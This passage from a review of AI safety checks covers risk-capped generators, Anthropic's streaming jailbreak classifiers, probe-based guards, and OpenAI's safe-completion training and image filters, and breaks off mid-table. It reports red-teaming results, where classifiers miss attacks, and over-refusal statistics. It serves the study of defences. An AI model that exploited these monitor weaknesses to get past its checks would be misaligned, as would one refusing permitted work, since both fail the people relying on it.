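| 2 | 12.5% | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 19.5% | 1 | 6 |

A tighter cap therefore requires more proposals per output only when the proposals come from the optimised generator. If a system always uses the generator that requires fewer proposals, it needs the most at a cap of 1, where the number depends on how much the two generators overlap. Here the overlap is 40%, but with an overlap of 0.1% the system would need 1,000 proposals for each output. Such a small overlap is more likely with long texts, because the ratio for a text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the optimised generator makes each token just 5% more likely, the ratio after 100 tokens is about 130.

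### Filtering medical claims

The first of the three main experiments tests only the modified risk control, with a single generator and no cap. It uses GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to nearly 5,000 medical questions. GPT-4o had split each answer into claims, and each claim had a confidence score. The filter removes claims below a threshold, and the loss is the share of remaining claims that are false.

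A stricter threshold can increase this loss. Suppose an answer contains four claims, and only the one with the highest score is false. A lenient threshold keeps all four, so 25% of the kept claims are false. A strict threshold keeps only the false claim, so the share rises to 100%. Earlier work avoided this problem by counting an answer as a failure if it contained any false claim. A stricter threshold cannot make such failures more likely, but this measure treats an answer with one false claim among twenty the same as one in which every claim is false.

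Prinster and colleagues tested targets from 0.5% to 10% over 25 random divisions of the data. The average share of false claims stayed at or below each target. Their method kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often far more. One alternative was the usual risk control with the stricter repair by Angelopoulos and colleagues. The other was Learn Then Test, which loses true claims partly because its guarantee is stronger. It keeps the risk within the target with high probability for the particular calibration data in use, rather than only on average.

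A claim counted as false if GPT-3.5-Turbo marked it as unsupported by a reference answer. A correct claim that the reference left out may have counted as false, and a wrong one may have passed. The filter controls the rate of claims marked as unsupported, which may differ from the rate of medical errors.

### Choosing what to learn from

The other two experiments use the cap. In one, a statistical model improves its predictions by choosing which records to learn from next, a method called *active learning*. The three datasets cover a robot arm's movements, the noise from aircraft wing sections and Americans' use of health care. The optimised generator favours the records the model is most uncertain about, while the safe generator favours typical ones.

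The data contained no real safety rules, so the researchers invented some. Records that departed from the main pattern in the data were likely to be "infeasible", so the rule conflicted directly with the model's tendency to choose unfamiliar records. On all three datasets, the capped system met the target of choosing infeasible records at most 20% of the time while its prediction error fell. In some cases, its final error was lower than that of the same system without a cap.

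That last result partly reflects the design of the test. Infeasible records had noisier measurements, so a learner that avoided them got better data. The test was also short, with each run starting from 48 records (about ten of them for calibration) and adding ten more.

### Sequences modelled on proteins

The experiment closest to protein design uses artificial puzzles called Ehrlich functions, not real proteins. These puzzles imitate the difficulties of designing biological molecules. Each candidate solution is a string of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32. It scores highly if it contains four hidden patterns of four symbols each, with set gaps between the symbols. Certain pairs of neighbouring symbols make the whole string infeasible, much as a laboratory may be unable to make some proteins.

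The researchers first ran a simple evolutionary search from one feasible string, which produced about 100,000 scored strings. To make the safe generator, they trained a small language model (14 million parameters) on pairs in which a modest edit had raised the score. In each of 20 further rounds, they trained the model to prefer high-scoring strings over low-scoring ones. They chose direct preference optimisation for this, a training method already known to produce many infeasible strings on these puzzles.

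The cap kept the share of infeasible strings within the levels the researchers chose, whereas the share soon rose above 80% without it. The capped system's scores still improved over the rounds, and it slightly outperformed the uncapped system when the researchers accepted a risk somewhat above 60%.

### Fewer wasted trials

Prinster and colleagues think that the capped system did better because it wasted fewer trials on infeasible strings. This is plausible, since 100 trials give 20 usable scores if 80% of strings are infeasible, and 40 if 60% are. The system discards rejected proposals before anyone tests them, so they use only computing time. The robot filters similarly sped up learning on tasks where an unfiltered learner kept crashing.

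However, the cap can be too tight. If the accepted risk is very low, nearly every trial is usable, but the strings are so close to those the safe generator already produced that few are improvements. The best level depends on how quickly the share of infeasible outputs rises as the system moves away from familiar ones, and on how much reward the less familiar outputs offer.

A supplementary experiment gave similar results. The researchers added the cap to an existing optimiser that learns to predict which points in a two-dimensional space are infeasible. They set the acceptable risk at 40%. By itself, the optimiser exceeded this limit at all three levels of randomness they tried. With the cap, it stayed well below 40% and found equally good or better solutions.

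None of these experiments isolates the cause. A direct test would give the uncapped system extra trials until it had as many usable results as the capped one, and then compare their solutions. Prinster and colleagues call this level of control "moderate", which could mislead, since it means accepting that more than six in ten outputs break the rule. A laboratory could accept that if a failed design wastes only materials. For medical advice, where a violation can hurt someone, the level of risk that is best for learning could be far higher than anyone should allow.

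### How far the guarantee reaches

For outputs that either meet the requirements or don't, the theorem for the cap limits the average risk to

target + max(target, 1 − target) × ε,

where ε is the average relative change in the cap when one calibration example is replaced by another. If the target is 10% and ε is 5%, the limit is 14.5%. If ε is 1%, it is 10.9%. The theorem needs no assumption about how smoothly the losses change, because moving the cap by 1% can't change the probability of any output by more than about 1%.

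The theorem assumes exact weights, which would require a sum over every order in which the data could have arrived. Prinster and colleagues instead approximate the weights by treating all past generators as one mixture, and they estimate the largest weight from a sample of proposals. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the version used in practice, though that version met its targets in the experiments.

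Even the ideal guarantee applies only to the average risk. In the first example, with a cap of 2, the overall risk is 12.5%, but every C design that gets through still has a 30% chance of failing. Similarly, if 5% of medical questions received answers made up entirely of false claims, and the other 95% received answers in which 5% of claims were false, the average would be 9.75%, within a target of 10%. That 5% of questions could include all those from patients with a rare disease.

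The average also covers different possible sets of calibration data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out for conformal risk control in general. A user normally has only one set, which may lead to a higher loss than the average. In the polyp experiment, the loss averaged 9.87% across the 1,000 divisions, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If those results followed a bell curve, nearly half were above 10%.

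The method also needs a starting generator that is safe enough. If the safe generator fails 4% of the time and the user will accept only 2%, the cap cannot bring the failure rate down to 2%. Prinster and colleagues reply that any existing system works as long as its risk is within the limit, and that a user who knows little can set a loose limit. That is true, but a loose limit makes the guarantee less useful.

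A safe generator with a narrow range also limits exploration. If it would produce a certain design once in a billion outputs, a cap of 100 allows that design at most once in ten million, before rescaling. The system can explore further over several rounds by using the latest capped generator as the new baseline, but each round needs fresh results for calibration.

Finally, the method assumes that only the generator's behaviour changes. If a medical system's users begin to ask about a new disease, or a laboratory changes its equipment, the old results no longer show how often each output fails. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such shifts and recalibrating when one appears. The method also requires both generators' probabilities for each output, so a developer who receives only finished text from a commercial model cannot apply the cap.

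## Classifiers that can stop a language model in mid-answer

Prinster and colleagues' cap limits a system's average failure rate but does not involve checking individual outputs. That is too weak for a public chatbot if one answer about chemical weapons could help someone kill many people. A verifier has to check each answer, and no grammar defines which answers are dangerous. Developers therefore train a *classifier*, a program that scores how likely a text is to belong to a category such as "harmful".

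Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it, so a check on the finished answer may come after the user has seen a violation. A *streaming* classifier scores the answer as it grows and stops it if the score crosses a threshold. Unlike masking, it doesn't steer the model towards a valid ending.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for Claude, Anthropic's language model. The system is mainly meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a way of writing prompts that gets round a model's safety training, and a universal one works on nearly every question in a field. Someone without expertise could use one to get the model's help with every step of a long technical process.

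### From written rules to a classifier

The policy, called a *constitution*, lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and describing common medicines.

A language model without safety training writes requests that cover the entries on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The developers create more examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. They also mix in many ordinary harmless conversations. They use this data to train two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. When the policy changes, they can edit the lists and generate new examples without retraining Claude itself.

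After each token, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the *complete* answer will be harmful. The system can't take back a decision to stop, so the outcome depends on the highest score the answer reaches at any point. Training therefore starts by using each token's score separately and gradually shifts to using the highest score so far.

Sharma and colleagues looked for the combination of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false rejections within fixed limits. The permitted list therefore also helps catch attacks. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold to stay within the limits, so it misses more attacks. In one experiment, adding the examples from the permitted list improved robustness by over 40%.

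### The first version

An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public website, too high a rate for a chatbot to be much use. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,700 hours attacking it, and none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The improved version used smaller classifiers, a longer permitted list and new thresholds. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers than without them, a difference of 19 conversations. The classifiers increased the amount of computation by 23.7%. In automated tests, the system blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude's safety training alone.

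Sharma and colleagues also compared safety training with classifiers on a sample of the human testers' prompts. A model without safety training gave substantial harmful detail in about 16% of cases, and safety training reduced this to 14%. Adding the request classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The testers wrote these prompts to get past the defences, so the comparison understates how well safety training handles plain requests.

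The rate of extra refusals varied with the type of question. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, the set of difficult science questions. They blocked 3.4% of everyday chemistry questions from real users, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. A working chemist would therefore notice the classifiers far more than the average user. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while blocking the same share of attacks.

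A software error made it look as if one tester had found a universal jailbreak. The error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, did find one universal jailbreak.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes the next version, which was meant to use less compute and be harder to break. The team built it in several steps.

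The first change replaced the two separate classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, because some answers look harmless until they are read with the request. It scores the request first, then uses the request as context to score the answer as it is generated. Testers found serious flaws at less than half the previous rate per attempt, but the checks used 50% more compute.

To reduce that overhead, Cunningham and colleagues added a smaller classifier that checked every exchange and passed about 10% on to the larger one, which made the decision. The smaller classifier could be allowed many false alarms because each one led to a second check rather than a refusal. This approach works well for a weak verifier if it makes most of its mistakes when it is unsure. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that when a different classifier passed on the half of its cases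 it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

With newer models and more efficient software, the two-stage system used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. The smaller classifier used a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, but it accounted for about 77% of the two-stage system's total because it ran on every exchange.

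Cunningham and colleagues then replaced it with a *linear probe*. For each token, a language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

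If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

A positive score means the exchange is more likely harmful than harmless. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. With a threshold of 0, the answer would continue.

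Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. The probe and classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than the two separate classifiers combined. The probe needs the second check because it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

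### What the new version achieved

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system refused 0.05%. If the system had refused everything the probe escalated, it would have refused about 110 times as many requests. Some of the refusals may have been correct, so the share of traffic wrongly refused could be lower than 0.05%.

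This table compares the four designs. A serious flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
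| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in computing overhead. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

The improvement in the refusal rate is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, and the drop from that to 0.05% is about a third. The two designs in between had lower refusal rates than the final one.

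Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak and one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to find. This is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce 3.7 serious flaws, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the test questions and rewards changed between rounds. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

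### Judging an unfinished answer

An answer that begins by stating how much of a medicine is an overdose may go on to explain when to call an ambulance. A classifier that stops the answer at the word "overdose" blocks that advice, but stopping it only once a violation is certain may let dangerous details through.

Sharma and colleagues checked how often their first version stopped too late. They cut off blocked answers where the classifier would have halted them, then used a language model to check the remaining text for harmful information. This check found some in 1.17% of all jailbreak attempts.

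False alarms add up over a long answer just as the warehouse robot's risk grew with each aisle it proposed. If a classifier wrongly flags each harmless token with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance that it stops a harmless answer of n tokens is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose the false-alarm rate per token, f, is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The classifier would then stop 5.9% of harmless answers that are 607 tokens long, about the average length in a sample of Claude's traffic, and 45% of those that are 6,000 tokens long. To stop only 0.05% of harmless 607-token answers, it could make at most one false alarm in about 1.2 million tokens.

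Errors on neighbouring tokens usually occur together, so a real classifier with the same f would stop fewer answers than this. But some systems accumulate risk by design. *TRACE* (2026) estimates a risk for each token and combines these estimates with the same kind of formula. The total can never fall, so a long harmless answer moves towards the threshold unless nearly every token scores close to zero.

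Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training and use a similar running average when the system is live. This reduces false alarms because a single high score is less likely to stop an answer. Averaging over far fewer or far more tokens lets more attacks through.

Cunningham and colleagues also changed how the probe learns from partial answers. Suppose two answers share a harmless first paragraph and only one of them later turns harmful. If every token is given the label of its complete answer, training pulls the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%. They instead give more weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. The harmless opening of a harmful answer then has little effect on training, while a high score anywhere in a harmless answer brings a large penalty.

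In tests, the averaging and the weighting each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both worked best. The best probe used activations from every layer of the model and let through about 1.4% of attacks. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) points out that this weighting may put the most weight on the wrong tokens early in training, when the probe's scores are unreliable. SingProbe therefore weights all tokens about equally until the scores begin to differ clearly. Ant Group has released probes for 29 open models and reports that they add less than 0.5% overhead to running a model.

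### Earlier stops, more false alarms

A guard can also learn to predict how harmful the rest of an answer will be. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) collected many partial answers, had four language models write four continuations each for every partial answer, and used a classifier to score how harmful each continuation was. They then trained a guard to predict the average score from the partial answer alone, and also tried training it on the highest or the lowest score.

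| Score used in training | Harmful answers stopped on time | Stopped late | Never stopped | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

"On time" means before the end of the passage marked as harmful, which was usually the first sentence. The harmless answers came from a test full of alarming words, so the classifier would block a smaller share of them in ordinary traffic. Using the highest score instead of the average halved late stops but blocked 50% more harmless answers. Using the lowest score let through only a few more harmless answers and more than tripled late stops.

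Some guards stop an answer before anything harmful has appeared in it. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked the first harmful token in 300 answers. Two existing guards trained on token-by-token labels tended to stop the answer before that token, which suggests that they were reacting to keywords.

### A guard that ignored the answer

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) report a more basic failure in their own open guard. They tested it on 332 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair responded to the same request, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The first version of the guard stopped only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never stopped only the safe one. When it stopped a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

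Lenin and colleagues concluded that the guard's verdicts depended mostly on the request and little on the answer. In its training data, 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so it had few examples from which to learn when an answer turns harmful. They created about 106,000 more examples, which paired safe and harmful answers to the same request. Half of the harmful answers began safely. They trained a copy of the guard on these examples and averaged its weights with those of the original.

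The final guard, HaloGuard 2.0, stops an answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. Requiring two tokens at the lower threshold prevents a single moderately high score from stopping an answer. The one-token condition lets the guard catch harmful answers of only one or two tokens, which a rule requiring a long run of high scores would miss.

Across six collections of test answers, the guard's rate of false rejections fell from 23.0% to 14.3%, and its rate of missed harmful answers fell from 30.2% to 19.5%. These results may overstate the guard's accuracy, because Lenin and colleagues used its mistakes on the same collections to decide which new examples to write. Error rates also varied widely between collections; the guard wrongly stopped 5% of the safe answers in one and 27% in another.

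Averaging the two sets of weights improved overall accuracy but made the guard worse at detecting harm that began partway through an answer. In an earlier round, the retrained copy caught 72.6% of such cases, while the averaged guard caught 47.6%. The averaged guard scored 81.0 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed harm and false alarms, and the copy scored 76.3. Lenin and colleagues suggest that developers who care most about stopping harmful answers early may prefer a guard with weights closer to the copy's.

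### A second check that looks ahead

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a slower check to a fast streaming guard. When the fast guard flags a token, a second copy of the model predicts roughly how the answer will continue and reasons about whether the whole answer would be safe. The system stops the answer only if both checks find it unsafe.

Wang and colleagues used this system to protect GPT-4o. Compared with the original fast guard, over-refusal on sensitive but harmless requests fell from 28.4% to 7.2%, and the share of successful attacks fell from 17.2% to 12.5%. Better training of the fast guard stopped more attacks, and the second check removed most of the over-refusal. Without the second check, the system refused 28.7% of the harmless requests and let 12.0% of attacks through, so adding it avoided about three quarters of the wrong refusals but raised the share of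 successful attacks by half a percentage point. With DeepSeek-R1 as the protected model, over-refusal fell from 19.4% to 9.4%.

FreoStream, like Anthropic's system, raises the alarm with a check that needs little compute and uses a better one to help decide. But FreoStream's slower check runs while the answer continues, so some harmful text could appear before that check finishes. Wang and colleagues measured wrong refusals, successful attacks and total running time, but not how much text appeared before each stop. HaloGuard and FreoStream used different tests, so their error rates don't show which is better. Neither system's error rates can be compared with Anthropic's 0.05%, which comes from ordinary traffic, where most requests are far from borderline.

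### Holding back a sentence

Even when a streaming guard works, the user may see some harmful text before the guard stops the model. For developers who can't accept this, Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text before displaying it.

*SentGuard* (2026) checks one sentence or part of a sentence at a time and gives formulas for the delay. Its average answer has 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. If the model pauses for every check, the delays add up to 576 milliseconds. The total is smaller if the model writes the next piece while the guard checks the previous one. At 100 tokens a second, each piece takes 100 milliseconds to write, so every check except the last finishes before the next piece is written, and the answer ends only 36 milliseconds later. At 500 tokens a second, the model writes faster than the guard can check, and the total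 delay rises to 276 milliseconds.

Holding text back also gives the guard more context. If the system holds back the sentence about an overdose until the model has written the next one, the guard can check whether the answer turns to first aid before classifying it.

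## OpenAI's shift from refusing requests to judging outputs

A streaming classifier can stop a dangerous answer, but it leaves the user with a fragment or nothing. OpenAI has tried to train the generator to write answers that don't need stopping. Before GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company trained its models to decide from the request whether to answer fully or refuse. It trained GPT-5 to give the most useful answer its policy allows, so the safety training now applies to the output rather than the request. OpenAI's newer image generators combine this training with separate verifiers, and the company has published test results for both.

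### One question in two wordings

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of the older, refusal-based method with a question about setting off firework material from a distance. The earlier model o3 supplied full specifications when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused in one sentence when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". Both versions asked for the same details, which are equally dangerous whatever the wording.

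Requests like this are called *dual-use* because a display technician and a bomb-maker could both send them. A model that can only comply or refuse has to guess who is asking. GPT-5 withheld the numbers but referred the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data sheets and licensed professionals. It also offered a circuit template to fill in with the manufacturer's figures.

### A reward for safe help

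OpenAI calls the new method *safe-completion* training. In its first stage, a model reads a request and the relevant policy, reasons about the policy and writes an answer. Another model removes unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains the generator on the remaining reasoning and answers without showing it the policy text, so it must learn to recall the rules. The examples teach it to answer fully, give only general guidance, or decline with a reason and alternatives.

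The second stage is reinforcement learning. One model scores each answer's safety, s, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. Another scores its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. With invented scores, the firework question might work out like this:

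| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| General guidance and sources | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| One-sentence refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Under this reward, the generator learns to give guidance. A model trained only to comply or refuse gets no credit for that middle option.

However, because the reward is a product, it allows some mild violations in exchange for more help, whereas a robot's shield would block them. If the full specifications broke the policy only slightly and scored 0.8 for safety, their reward would be 0.8, higher than that of the guidance. The scoring models also work only during training, so they cannot stop a bad answer once the generator is in use.

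OpenAI also had to change its policy on wrongdoing. Under the old rules, the model had to refuse requests that resembled a search for "advice or instructions". The new rules depend on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For example, the model may now describe car thieves' well-known methods in broad terms, but not give a working procedure. The request still matters in one case, when a user states a clear intent to cause harm. The model must then refuse to give even general information that it could give to someone else.

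### Results by intent

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. They compared two pairs of models. The first pair resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. A language model sorted the prompts by apparent intent and graded the answers, rating the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4.

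| Apparent intent | Safety, matched pair | Helpfulness, matched pair | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher |

The matched pair gives better evidence about the training method. In that comparison, the new method's safety gain was on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is hardest to guess. The new method did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

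The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts partly reflects how helpfulness was scored. A bare refusal scored 1, safety education scored 2 and useful alternatives scored 3, so a model could gain a point or two by refusing more helpfully. The grader also tended to label some dual-use prompts as malicious.

The remaining errors were less severe in both pairs. On malicious prompts, fewer of the unsafe answers were highly harmful and more were low-harm. On benign and dual-use prompts, the shift was mainly from moderate harm to low or negligible harm. In a separate test of 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the matched pair, safety on these prompts was unchanged and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

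The reward may explain the milder errors, since it penalises severe violations most, but the experiments don't isolate that cause.

### Less refusal, but less detail

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for general readers, acknowledges that the training makes models "more conservative about potentially unsafe content even when they do comply". A display technician who sent the first version of the firework question would have received the numbers from o3 but not from GPT-5, although GPT-5 would still have said more than a bare refusal.

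The automatic helpfulness scores don't reflect this loss because they exclude unsafe answers. If o3 gave the technician the full specifications and the grader marked that answer unsafe, it didn't count towards o3's helpfulness score, however useful it was.

Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. For the two matched models, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%; the rest were ties. The results for GPT-5 and o3 were similar. The new method therefore seems to help the average user, but specialists who need exact details could still be worse off.

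Other researchers have tried to improve the refusals themselves. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adds explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Checks before and after an image

An output check has more information in an image generator than in a chatbot, because the system can inspect the whole picture before the user sees any of it. In OpenAI's current design, described in its September 2026 *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first checks the request. A second model, trained to reason about the policy, then checks any text and images that go into the generator, and later the finished image. The system blocks the image if any check finds a violation.

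OpenAI tested the system on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With the main new model, 77.0% of prompts led to a safe image, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe image that the user would have seen. The previous version, Images 2.0, let 1.64% through on the same test, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The share of prompts blocked by the checks varied widely by category. For sexual content, the checks blocked 89.1% of prompts, 10.4% led to a safe image, and 0.52% ended in an unsafe image reaching the user. For instructions and other help with wrongdoing, the checks blocked 10.2%, 86.9% led to a safe image, and 2.86% got through. The wrongdoing category thus had the higher failure rate, even though far more of its prompts led to safe images. One possible reason is that a classifier can detect nudity from the picture alone but may need specialist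 knowledge to tell whether a diagram would help someone commit a crime.

### Fewer bad images, but harder to catch

The April 2026 results for Images 2.0 separate the generator from its checks more clearly. The system has a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, which can reason and search the web before drawing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained the thinking mode with safe-completions, so it often turns a forbidden request into a permitted image.

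OpenAI generated images from the same adversarial prompts in both modes, identified those that broke the policy and measured how many of them each check would have caught:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
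| Violations caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed violations as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode cut the violation rate v by more than two thirds, but the missed share m more than tripled, so v × m, the share of all images that were unsafe and got through, stayed almost the same. If m had stayed at 3.9%, only about 18 unsafe images would have passed in thinking mode instead of 58. The missed share probably rose because the training removed many of the obvious violations and left subtler ones. In the coding tests, too, a strong model's remaining errors were more likely to pass.

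These results support using a less cautious generator with good checks. In standard mode, the checks cut unsafe images from 22.0% to 0.87%, whereas thinking mode without checks would have let through 6.7%. With the checks in place, using the more cautious thinking mode made almost no difference to the final rate of unsafe images. Thinking mode may still be better for users, who more often receive a permitted image instead of a block, but OpenAI didn't measure how many found that image useful.

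The two checks also made largely separate mistakes, unlike the language model judges that accepted many of the same wrong mathematics answers. In standard mode, the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 violations that the image check missed, or 69%, only slightly below the 77% it caught overall. In thinking mode, it caught 46% of the violations that the image check missed and 48% of all violations.

The main gap in these results is that OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 2,427 standard-mode images that met the policy the checks would have wrongly blocked. This matters because a system that blocked every image would score 100% on safety. The two modes also differ in more than their safety training, since only one can reason and use tools. OpenAI had retrained the checks using feedback from its own products, so they may work less well with another company's generator.

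OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports both catch rates and false rejections for output checks on video. The company ran the checks on videos from a "helpful-only" version of the generator, which tries to fulfil every request. Across six categories, the checks caught 95.1% to 99.7% of unsafe videos and wrongly blocked 0.9% to 5.4% of acceptable ones. Self-harm had the highest rate of both. The checks were therefore fairly accurate with a highly permissive generator in this test, but the Images 2.0 results suggest that they may catch a smaller share of violations from a more cautious one.

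### What the chat model's refusals added

An older test measured safety and over-refusal, with and without a cautious generator in front of the checks. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, the system had three layers. The chat model could refuse to start the image tool. If it started the tool, classifiers could block the prompt. After the image was finished, further classifiers and a reasoning model could block the output.

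OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports how often the system avoided producing unsafe images and how often it avoided refusing permitted requests. It gives both results for the two blocking layers alone and then with the chat model's refusals added.

| Test prompts | Avoided unsafe images: blocking only | With chat refusals | Avoided over-refusal: blocking only | With chat refusals |
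|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human testers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Generated automatically | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

On the human testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals improved safety by 1.6 percentage points but increased over-refusal by 8.5. If each score is a share of its own group of requests, then with 1,000 forbidden and 1,000 permitted requests, the refusals would prevent 16 unsafe images and block 85 acceptable ones. They would be worthwhile only if an unsafe image did more than five times as much harm as a wrong refusal. For violent, abusive or hateful images, the ratio was slightly better: refusals improved safety by 3.8 points and increased over-refusal by 12.2.

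On prompts that reflected real-world use, the refusals made little difference to either score. This result matters more to ordinary users than the adversarial results. The system also let through a larger share of unsafe images on these prompts than on the testers' deliberate attacks, and OpenAI doesn't explain why.

This is the most direct evidence here that checks can let a generator refuse less, but it is limited because OpenAI tuned the layers to work together. Without the chat model's refusals, the company might have set the blocking thresholds differently, and users might have sent more forbidden requests once they learned that the chat model would pass them on. OpenAI also didn't test the chat model's refusals alone or separate prompt blocking from output blocking, so the scores can't show how much of the benefit came from judging the finished image.

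OpenAI did not allow users to edit realistic pictures of children, so it used a classifier to check uploaded photographs for them. To be cautious, OpenAI tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test, it recognised 97% of the photographs of children, but one in five of the images it labelled as children showed something else, often a young-looking adult.

OpenAI also changed what it permits. Its earlier DALL·E image generators tried to block every picture of a public figure, while GPT-4o allowed pictures of adult public figures subject to other rules. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour described the launch as a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm. Part of any fall in refusals between the two generations therefore comes from the looser policy rather than from more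 accurate enforcement.

### Guards that predict the answer

A guard that checks only the request may block it even when the generator would have refused or answered safely. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) tested an alternative, OutGuard, on two open models that take images and text, LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen 3.5. Before the model delivers an answer, OutGuard uses the model's activations to predict whether the answer will be harmful.

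Li and Zhan had language models label the training answers, counting harmful answers to harmful requests as unsafe and refusals or warnings as safe. They then trained a small classifier for each layer of the generator, kept the most accurate ones and took a majority vote of their predictions.

They also retrained LoD, an existing guard that judges requests, with the same labels. These are the results for LLaVA:

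| Guard | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked | Harmless but alarming requests blocked |
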